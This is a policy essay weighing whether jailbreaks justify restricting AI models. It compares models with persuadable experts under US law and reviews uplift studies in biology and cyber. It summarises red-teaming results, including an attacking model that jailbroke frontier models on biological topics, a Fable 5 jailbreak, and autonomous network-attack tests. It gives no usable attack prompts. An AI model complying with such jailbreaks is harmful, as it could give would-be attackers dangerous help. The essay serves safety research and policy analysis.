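Even if jailbreaking a model were much like persuading a chemist to reveal information, the argument would be incomplete, because society has a reason to leave the chemist alone that is unrelated to how dangerous she is. Keeping her from the public would take away her liberty although she has done nothing wrong. When a government limits access to a model, the restriction affects its users and developer. Their interests matter, but are more like those of people who want to consult the chemist. The fairer comparison is therefore with limits on what an expert may tell people and whom she may help, and US law contains many such limits.

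Export law applies to conversations as well as goods. The deemed-export rule that Lutnick applied to Fable 5, part of the Export Administration Regulations, also covers an engineer who describes controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States. Whether she needs a licence depends on the technology and the colleague's nationality. For example, she may need one to explain how to build certain fermenters, which can grow pathogens as well as vaccines, to a Chinese colleague but not to a German one. If a licence is required, she needs it even if she is discreet and her colleague has no bad intentions.

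The regulations exclude much expert knowledge, including published information, the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, and what universities teach in their regular courses. A foreign student can therefore learn the principles of fermentation from a professor without either needing a licence.

Another rule requires American experts, wherever they are, to get a licence before supporting certain foreign weapons programmes, including chemical and biological ones, even if none of the information they provide is itself controlled. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security used this rule to require licences from Americans who support advanced chip production at certain factories in China.

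Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, which Congress enacted in 1999, makes it a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular student intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

A lecturer who explains the chemistry of explosives to a class without that intent or knowledge has not broken this law, even if a student later builds a bomb. A chemist who believed a student's lie about why he wanted the information has not broken it either. The statute thus supports the responsibility claim, but under it the same explanation can be lawful or criminal depending on what the people involved intend and know.

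**Advice to terrorist groups.** Federal law also prohibits giving "expert advice or assistance" to foreign organisations that the State Department has designated as terrorist. This covers advice that draws on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. An expert who gives such advice commits a crime if she knows that the group has been designated or engages in terrorism, even if she wants to help it do something peaceful.

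The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach two designated groups to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid even this, partly because such help can free a group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy. The plaintiffs could still write and speak about the same subjects independently, but they could not work with those groups.

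**Vetting for work with pathogens.** Scientists need approval to handle the pathogens and toxins on the government's list of select agents, and the FBI first checks each applicant against criminal, immigration and other records. The law bars fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users and some other groups from possessing these agents. Approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, which include Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, the laboratory must also assess whether each scientist is suitable, keep that assessment up to date, and have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

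These checks control access to the material. A microbiologist who fails them cannot work with the live agent, but she can still read the literature, publish and teach. A model supplies information rather than pathogens, so the rules for information are the closer parallel. Those rules are much looser for published biology.

The strictest limits on information apply to state secrets. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons until the government declassifies it, and officials have applied this even to information that private citizens worked out on their own. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and conversations with people who worked in the field. The government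 dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. It had considered the subject reason enough to intervene, and had taken legal action against the article rather than the experts who talked to Morland.

Clearances are also the main case in which US officials ask whether someone could persuade an expert to reveal information. Under government guidelines in force since 2017, they consider whether a foreign contact might manipulate or pressure the applicant, and whether debts might tempt her to break the law for money. They can refuse a clearance without evidence that she has ever revealed anything, and must resolve any doubts in favour of national security. An applicant who is refused remains free and can still use her general knowledge, but she does not get access to the secrets.

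Denying someone a security clearance is the closest human counterpart to restricting a model because of a jailbreak, and it weakens the danger claim. The government treats persuadability as a sufficient reason to deny access to a small class of especially dangerous information, and it acts before any harm occurs. But most chemists, biologists and programmers never need a clearance, and their lectures and consulting work remain lawful even if they are easily persuaded.

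### Paying weapons scientists to stay at home

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, governments faced the problem of persuadable experts on a large scale. Thousands of scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons suddenly earned very little, and Western officials feared that other states would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre opened in Ukraine, and the US Department of Energy ran its own programmes. Together they supported tens of thousands of people.

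The fear had some basis. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in *International Security* in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do. The programmes were also not well targeted. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that more than half the scientists in the Energy Department projects it examined had never claimed any weapons experience.

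In this case, officials considered persuadable experts a serious danger and tried to reduce the temptation without locking anyone up. That fits the claim that such experts are dangerous, but it does not show that officials rejected restrictions on principle. Washington had no power to confine scientists living under other governments, and export controls on weapons technology stayed in place throughout. This approach also has no direct equivalent for models, since a salary cannot make a model less willing to answer.

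### What the comparison implies for access to models

A narrower version of the danger claim holds. The law seldom restricts an expert merely because someone could persuade her, so the mere possibility of a jailbreak is a poor reason to withdraw a model. But society does restrict experts. The law leaves ordinary expertise open to everyone and attaches conditions to dangerous help. Those conditions depend mostly on who receives the help, what they intend to do with it, and what it concerns.

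Developers already have rough equivalents for models. Blocking most biology questions limits answers by subject, and trusted access limits them by recipient and purpose. Prosecutors can also charge a user who gets a model's help with an attack. A developer that takes the human comparison seriously would therefore answer most questions from anyone and put conditions on a limited set of capabilities.

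The rules about intent and knowledge are harder to apply to a model because they work by deterring the expert. A chemist who knows she could go to prison has good reason to question a stranger who makes an odd request. The threat of punishment cannot deter a model, so safeguards have to take the place of conscience and fear, and a jailbreak defeats some of those safeguards. The legal duties must therefore fall on the user and the developer. This makes conditions on access more important for a model than for a chemist, especially since a chemist can advise only a few people at a time.

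Whether the June order was justified by this standard depends on what the jailbreak unlocked. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless, an export-control lawyer, calls the government's case persuasive. She regards a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability that export controls are meant to govern. She argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to suspend access first and examine the technical merits later. She adds that export law has barely begun to settle how serious a vulnerability must be to justify a recall.

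Her reading partly fits the human rules, because the order depended on the recipient's nationality, but the order was much broader than those rules. If a stranger talked an engineer into revealing controlled plans, the government could penalise the engineer or the employer and demand tighter precautions. It would not normally ban the engineer from all discussion with foreigners. The order kept foreign nationals from using Fable 5 even for tasks that no export rule covers, such as translating a letter or planning a lesson.

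Officials could reply that limits by subject work only while the safeguards hold, so a broken safeguard leaves no way to separate the dangerous uses from the rest. This is a good reply if the jailbreak is universal. A narrow jailbreak leaves most of the limits working, so the comparison with a human expert then supports fixing the safeguard, or putting conditions on the affected capability, while everyone else keeps using the model.

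## What changes when the expert is available to everyone?

A chemist who gives in to a persuasive stranger has helped one person, but a model is available to millions of people at once, and a trick that works for one user may work for all the others. A person can therefore accept that the law seldom restricts persuadable experts and still want tighter limits on a model that is no easier to persuade.

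### How a model's reach differs from an expert's

A human expert has limited time, so few strangers ever get to question her, and anyone who wants a dangerous answer from her has to find her and hold her attention. By contrast, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and Google's Gemini app has over a billion monthly users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Anthropic is smaller and disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, without saying how many were businesses. Hardly any of these people want to hurt anyone, but if one ChatGPT user in a million did, that would be 1,200 people.

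Users can also keep trying after a model refuses them. A chemist who has turned away a suspicious stranger will be on her guard if he comes back, and she may call the police. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, notes that some developers, including Anthropic, can end a conversation that turns dangerous, while others let the user continue after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure would usually be lower, because attempts are not independent and a model that refuses one request will often refuse similar ones.

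Asking a person for help also means letting that person in on the plan or telling a convincing lie, and the need for secrecy badly hampers plotters. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the main observations of a team, led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that interviewed former members about the cult's weapons programmes. One is that the cult's leaders did most of the important work themselves, which made it easier to hide but cut them off from people with skills they lacked. A model would have let them consult a specialist without recruiting one. People who act alone would gain even more. Klempner cites a study of lone actors involved in terrorist plots between 1990 and 2012, which classed 52.9% of them as socially isolated, and he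 argues that a model can be both partner and mentor to such people.

A plot that draws on several fields needs either several experts or one model. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Aum's leading biologist was a virologist, although the cult's plans depended on bacteria. A frontier model has at least textbook knowledge of virology, bacteriology, chemistry and engineering. Klempner, who works for the AI safety-testing company Alice, reports that in one of its tests a leading model gave detailed help with every stage of a biological attack in a single conversation. Alice's specialists reviewed the answers in its tests and counted an answer as a failure if they judged it both highly unsafe and usable. They assessed only the text, so the tests don't show whether a novice could follow the instructions. Alice also has a commercial interest in finding such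 failures.

Finally, a story that fools one chemist may not fool her colleague, but a prompt that works for one user of a model can work for the rest, because they all use the same model. In the Wharton experiments, one persuasive prompt worked on GPT-4o mini in nearly all of 1,000 conversations. Once somebody publishes a technique that reliable, others can use it without any skill. Many people look for such techniques as soon as a model comes out. Klempner reports that within two days of Fable 5's release, a researcher had got it to comply with requests about explosives and dangerous chemistry.

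### Monitoring a model and monitoring people

The developer benefits from this uniformity as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a company can update the safety filters, watch for patterns of misuse, cut off a user, or shut the whole system down as long as it keeps the model on its own computers. It can do none of this with an open-weight model. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, the fix covered everyone who used Fable 5 from the day it returned, whereas no government could make every chemist in the country able to resist a particular lie.

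A conversation with a chemist usually leaves no record. An AI developer can store and search conversations with its model, and may notice that one account has asked for the parts of a plan over several weeks, or that many accounts are using the same jailbreak. This weakens the argument from privacy, because a plotter who uses a model to hide his plans from his colleagues is still disclosing them to the developer.

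But a record helps only if somebody examines it in time. In 1993, Aum members sprayed what they hoped was anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential area, and neighbours complained about the smell. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, the police also had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons, but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. A developer whose systems flag huge numbers of conversations could miss a warning in much the same way. Even if the developer notices and closes the account, the user may open another, and only the police can arrest him.

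Even so, the fear of being watched can seriously disrupt a plot. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because it worried that the police could trace a purchase. In 1990 the police, who knew nothing about the weapons, arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes.

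Klempner argues that AI users who believe a company knows who they are, even loosely, will behave differently from those who think they are anonymous. If he is right, even a fairly weak identity check would deter some attackers, and a developer would gain more from monitoring when users know about it.

### What an expert can teach at the bench

Besides answering questions, an expert who agrees to help a novice can stand beside him in the laboratory and correct his mistakes before they ruin the work. In this way she passes on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully put into writing.

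Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, argues that outsiders underestimate how much biological weapons programmes depend on knowledge gained through practice. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she examined the former American and Soviet programmes and the smaller ones of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She found that the right information and trained staff did not guarantee success. Much also depended on how managers organised the work and whether conditions allowed people to share what they knew. Covert programmes suffered most because secrecy made sharing harder.

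Her later book explains why written instructions don't solve the problem. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of the book, quotes her observation that scientists adapt a procedure as they use it and rarely write down the changes. The procedure therefore usually reaches a new laboratory with a researcher who can demonstrate it. The discussion also shows how much depends on organisation. The American programme remained weak because of poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority. In the Soviet Union, central planning and secrecy led some staff to fake results, and the programme produced weapons only because it had a state's resources.

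Aum was rich for a terrorist group, with about 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars spent on its weapons. Its senior members included a doctor as well as the virologist. Yet as far as anyone knows, its biological attacks harmed nobody, but its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Danzig thought this was because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. If so, written help from a model may add more in chemistry than in biology, at least for someone already trained.

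Bleek concludes that the biological programme had more than one fatal weakness, so if the cult had overcome one obstacle, the next would probably have stopped it. Advice that removed a single obstacle would barely have improved its chances. But he cautions against generalising from such a strange group. He blames its failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and expects that others might be less inept. Danzig's team also found reasons for concern, since the cult kept trying despite repeated failures and accidents, and eventually succeeded with sarin.

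Whether a model can replace an expert in the laboratory is disputed. In a January 2024 interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new technologies, including AI, do not remove the expertise barrier because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. Klempner replies that a frontier model may be able to tell a user why an experiment failed, which a manual cannot do.

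Zhang cites some evidence for Klempner's view. In tests that OpenAI published in August 2025, the best models came within five percentage points of its estimate of expert performance on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and newer models are more capable. But a written test can cover only the part of a skill that people can put into words. A novice may also miss a detail that an expert in the room would see at once, and he can't ask about what he hasn't noticed. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to watch people attempt the practical work.

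Work in computer security doesn't require a laboratory. A model can write code, run it and correct it, as Mythos does, so the user has far less to do to turn advice into action. The officials who took Fable 5 offline were worried about hacking, so the failures of past biological programmes don't address their concern.

### An invented example

These differences pull in opposite directions, and a simple calculation can show how they combine:

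expected successes = seekers × chance of obtaining help × added chance of success

The figures below are invented. They assume that 1,000 people want help with a particular attack, and that the help raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000 for each person who gets it. This increase is the uplift. Expected successes are the average number of extra attacks that succeed because of the help.

| Source of help | Chance of obtaining help | Expected successes |
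|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.3% | 0.0003 |
| A jailbroken model | 50% | 0.05 |
| The same model, with monitoring that stops nine in ten of those who obtain help | 5% | 0.005 |

Without monitoring, the model leads to about 167 times as many successful attacks as the human experts, and about 17 times as many with monitoring. To bring attacks down to the experts' level, monitoring would have to stop 99.4% of the people who obtain help. On these figures, the scale argument is sound, and a developer could not answer it just by saying that it keeps logs.

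The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a model's help is as useful as a person's. If an expert's supervision at the bench made her help ten times as useful, the figure for human experts would rise to 0.003, not far below the figure for the monitored model. The second is that the same number of people seek help in each case, although a model may attract some who would never dare to approach a chemist. Klempner adds that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. If so, a model that halved the effort would double the number who persevere.

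The number of seekers doesn't matter if the added chance is zero. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything Amazon obtained from Fable 5, it is irrelevant how many people could have used the technique. If officials were right that the technique could unlock what only Mythos could do, general release made the danger far greater. Wide access multiplies any uplift but is not evidence of it, so a government that cites a model's popularity still needs evidence that the jailbroken help adds something.

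### When the harm would be catastrophic

For the worst harms, even a tiny uplift may seem enough to justify restricting access. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the unmonitored model in the example would cause 50,000 expected deaths. If the added chance were only 1 in 10 million, the model would still cause 50 expected deaths. No experiment could detect an uplift that small, since one would need many millions of participants. A government that waited for a measurement would wait forever and might be ignoring a serious danger.

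The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason to accept weaker evidence of uplift when a model might help someone start an epidemic than when it might help someone commit a minor fraud. But if nobody can measure the added chance, whoever picks the number can get any answer they want. No evidence shows whether the chance is 1 in 10 million, which gives 50 expected deaths, or 1 in 10 billion, which gives one-twentieth of a death. The same reasoning also supports access, because some users work on vaccines, and a tiny chance that the model helps one of them prevent an epidemic would count for just as much.

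Experts have overestimated such dangers before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on that scale followed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US government laboratory, who already had skills and access that most terrorists lack.

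That record is stronger evidence against a high risk than against a low one. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1% a year, there would still be about a 78% chance of going 25 years without one. And for most of the years since those predictions, would-be attackers had no capable AI model to consult.

Another reply is that the same reasoning would also rule out libraries and search engines, which cover every field and serve everyone without asking for a reason. Klempner himself writes that bomb-making manuals and virology papers have always circulated and that nearly half of lone actors consult them. A good library has surely improved some would-be attacker's chances by 1 in 10 million. If any uplift above zero justified withdrawing access whenever the possible harm was large enough, governments should have closed libraries long ago.

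This reply refutes the claim that any uplift justifies restricting access, but someone could still argue that a model's uplift is much larger than a library's. Unlike a book, a model can fit its answer to one person's situation and suggest why an attempt failed. Societies also know roughly how much harm comes with public libraries, having lived with them for generations, but they have had only months to learn about the latest frontier models. Even libraries are restricted, since the law keeps nuclear weapon designs off their shelves.

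A government that fears a catastrophe can reasonably act before anyone has measured precisely how much the model would help someone cause one, especially if the restriction is mild or temporary. But it needs some reason to think that this particular model offers more than books and search results do. That reason could be near-expert scores on troubleshooting questions, or a finding by independent specialists that the jailbroken answers solve a problem that novices usually can't.

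## Does jailbroken help let people do what they otherwise could not?

Researchers have to compare what people achieve with and without a model to test the uplift premise. Most of these comparisons are in biology, and the results depend heavily on whether participants work at a computer or in a laboratory. There are few such comparisons in computer security, but there are records of real attacks.

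### How researchers measure uplift

Evidence about uplift comes mainly from four methods.

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | Give a model difficult questions with known answers, and sometimes give experts the same questions | What the model knows | Whether an untrained person could get the answer, recognise that it is right and use it |
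| Planning exercises | Ask people to plan an attack with or without a model, then have experts score the plans | Whether the model improves plans | Whether any of the plans would work, since nobody carries them out |
| Randomised laboratory trials | Assign people at random to attempt a harmless practical task with or without a model | Whether the model improves practical results | How people with more skill or newer models would do, and whether anyone could complete a whole project |
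| Records of misuse | Study what real attackers did | That attackers used a model, and for what | What they would have achieved without it, and how many cases nobody noticed |

Benchmarks are the cheapest of these. Developers give particular attention to the Virology Capabilities Test, the non-profit SecureBio's set of 322 questions about solving problems in virus experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models at the time scored between 55% and 61%. Such results helped persuade developers to strengthen their safeguards. High scores are good evidence that a model has expert knowledge, but weaker evidence that a novice could use that knowledge, because the questions use technical language that a novice may not know.

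Experts also read chatbots' answers and judge how dangerous they are. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes a test by the Stanford microbiologist David Relman. He said that a chatbot had volunteered extra steps for a hypothetical attack and was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers in the report reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Relman is well qualified to judge whether an answer is hazardous, but a transcript alone cannot settle whether it would help someone do harm they otherwise could not.

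### Planning exercises

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran one of the largest planning exercises, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 527 non-experts to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Participants in every field except the nuclear one had to have passed at least one relevant college course. Some planned with a search engine and others with a frontier model that had not yet been released. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

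The researchers called uplift material only if the improvement was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch with the model and in plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields.

In the chemical field, experts rated 69% of the cases they reviewed as containing expert-level instruction, yet the plans showed no material uplift, so expert-level answers don't guarantee much better plans. A model can still have an effect without meeting such a strict threshold, and this one helped people improve the non-scientific parts of existing chemical plans. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological field, repeated the tests, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

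Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise by RAND, a US research institute, which found no significant difference between teams with and without a language model. The exercise involved only 15 teams, and the models dated from the summer of 2023 and are far behind current ones.

At least one small trial has tested models from 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's own model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus, using only the model they were given. Beam's users produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and their best score was lower. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons.

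The trial can't support that conclusion. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and the results were not statistically significant, and comparing two models can't show how either compares with no model. The plans that scored zero at least suggest that neither model made the task easy. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but no laboratory trial results for 2026 models appear to be public yet.

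### Biology at a computer

Models help novices much more clearly with biology problems that can be solved on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several models from 2025 with novices who had only the internet, using eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between having the models and not having them. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

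The main finding, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high, just over 17% compared with about 5%, which is still a large improvement. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison between the two groups of novices is more informative.

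The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues infer that participants were not getting the most out of the models, so more practised users might gain more.

The exception to the overall pattern was a long virology problem, on which novices with models scored slightly worse than those without, though the difference was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on. They suggest this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. If so, models help partly by letting people find published work faster. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, and the models refused some requests, so it is hard to draw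 firm conclusions.

### Biology in a laboratory

Laboratory trials are rarer because they are expensive and slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a pilot study in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a marker protein. One group had an AI model and the other had only the internet. The researchers say such a study can take months to plan and run. By the time the results come out, developers have usually released better models.

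*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group with access to only the internet.

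Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used by researchers to carry genes into cells. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but were not taught laboratory methods. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

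The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is well within what chance would produce. The differences on individual tasks were not statistically significant either, although the group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five.

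The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also got further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of that group completed 21 of them.

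The trial found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that there is none. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% to finish without models and 40.4% with them. At the completion rate they saw, a model that doubled the odds of finishing would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time.

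Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling. They put the probability that the effect is positive at about 86%. The most reasonable interpretation is that the models of mid-2025 probably helped a little and that a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely.

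Even a large effect on these tasks would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon. The researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the procedures and let participants attempt each task separately. But the participants had only four hours of training with language models, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could enable.

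### Why better plans need not produce better results

One of the two biology studies found a large benefit and the other a small one, mainly because participants had to do different things with the help they received. The models' abilities don't explain the difference, since both studies used similar models.

A benchmark supplies a well-formed question, but a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. A model may suggest something he didn't think to ask about, as Relman's chatbot did, but he would have trouble telling a useful suggestion from a mistake. Joe Torres, a senior researcher on the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

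The help models gave with designing DNA on a computer did not carry over to the laboratory. In the computer study, novices with models scored 77.8% on a task that involved designing DNA fragments, while those without scored 16.7%. In the laboratory trial, participants also had to choose suitable fragments and then assemble them. The models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The tasks differed in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

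Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because a video can convey tacit knowledge, such as a technique that is hard to describe. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. During the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

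Good advice also adds little if it doesn't help with the hardest steps. Suppose a project has two planning steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and two practical steps, each with a 10% chance. The project has a 0.81% chance of succeeding. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this only to 1%, even though it would look impressive in a planning exercise. If the model also raised the chance of success on each practical step to 20%, the project's chance would rise to 4%, nearly five times the original.

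This gap between computer and laboratory may be smaller for people with some university training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much the models helped, but they could check this only for growing cells, and none of their participants had much experience.

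Automation could also narrow the gap. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, on three biological tasks that require software. Every agent did better than the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a model from 2025 wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled the intended DNA. A robot can replace some of the manual skill a novice lacks, but somebody still has to obtain the robot, supply it and recognise when something has gone wrong.

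### Jailbreaks without a comparison group

None of the studies so far set out to measure the effect of a jailbreak. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, July 2026) seems to fill this gap. It describes a model that the laboratory trained to jailbreak other models on biological subjects. According to its abstract, selected designs from jailbroken models "can be physically realized under controlled experimental settings".

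The evidence for the bypasses is fairly strong. On one set of specialised tasks, the attacking model obtained dangerous answers from GPT-5.5 in 60% of cases and from Claude Opus 4.8 in 26%. On a broader set, 10 of the 14 models tested gave a dangerous answer to every task. But these measures are generous, because the attacking model had up to 18 attempts at each task and one dangerous answer counted as a success. Another language model, GPT-4o, decided which answers were dangerous.

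The body of the paper does not support the abstract's claim about physical results. In the section headed as laboratory results, the Shanghai researchers write that they did not make the hazardous proteins, for biosafety reasons. They describe laboratory methods that somebody could use, but their results for the models' designs come from software that compares genetic sequences and predicts protein structure. They were right not to make the proteins, but the abstract's claim depends on laboratory work that nobody did.

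The study also had no comparison group. The researchers simulated two kinds of attacker, one with some biological knowledge and one with none, and recorded three models' responses. They did not recruit real novices or ask anyone to attempt the same work with a search engine or textbook. They also report that the models guided the simulated novice even without sophisticated jailbreak techniques. If so, that guidance did not depend on such techniques.

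The paper therefore gives good support to the bypass premise of the argument for restriction. It gives some support to the hazard premise, since the software's predictions give specialists reason to look more closely. It does not measure uplift, although the Shanghai researchers conclude that frontier models "dangerously lower the barrier" to creating biological threats.

### From an unrestricted model to a jailbroken one

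Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers on the models in their trial. This was sensible for measuring how much the models could help a novice, but the trial did not measure how much help a jailbreak would give. A person who jailbreaks a public model may get only some of the help that an unrestricted version would give, and may lose time to refusals or have the account closed. A trial with an unrestricted model is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the same person could gain by jailbreaking that model. If that limit is low, a jailbreak of the model is not much of a threat, but if it is high, further testing is needed to find out how much of the help a jailbreak releases.

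In the computer study, by contrast, participants used models with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But these participants had not necessarily bypassed any safeguards. Many of the questions came from scientific benchmarks, and the models may have treated them as ordinary biology questions. The figure suggests that safeguards seldom interfered with these tasks, but does not show how they would respond to someone openly asking for a weapon.

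The best models can lose little of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tried 28 jailbreaks on multiple-choice science questions and found an average performance loss of 33.1% for a small model but only 7.7% for the most capable one tested. Some people argue that jailbroken answers are too degraded to matter, since a convoluted prompt may make a model reason less well, but these results make that a poor reason for reassurance about the best models.

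### Tests of hacking ability

AISI tests hacking ability by giving a model access to a simulated network and seeing how far it gets in an attack. In one of its two simulations, the model attacks a company's network. The full attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Mythos had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

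These tests measure capability rather than uplift, because they have no human participants to compare. But a user needs much less skill when a model can complete most of an attack alone, so capability is a better guide to uplift here than in biology. An unskilled person directing such a model without restrictions could probably attempt attacks that were previously beyond his ability.

However, the simulations are easier than many real targets. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. A real attacker would also have to choose a target and avoid being caught. As with the laboratory trial, the results don't show how much of the capability a particular jailbreak would make available. AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 fell far short of a complete attack.

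### Recorded misuse

Records of misuse are the only evidence about people who intend harm. No one is publicly known to have used a chatbot to carry out a successful biological attack. Such attacks were extremely rare before chatbots existed, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the models give attackers no added ability. Cyberattacks are far more common, and investigators have documented several in which AI played a large part.

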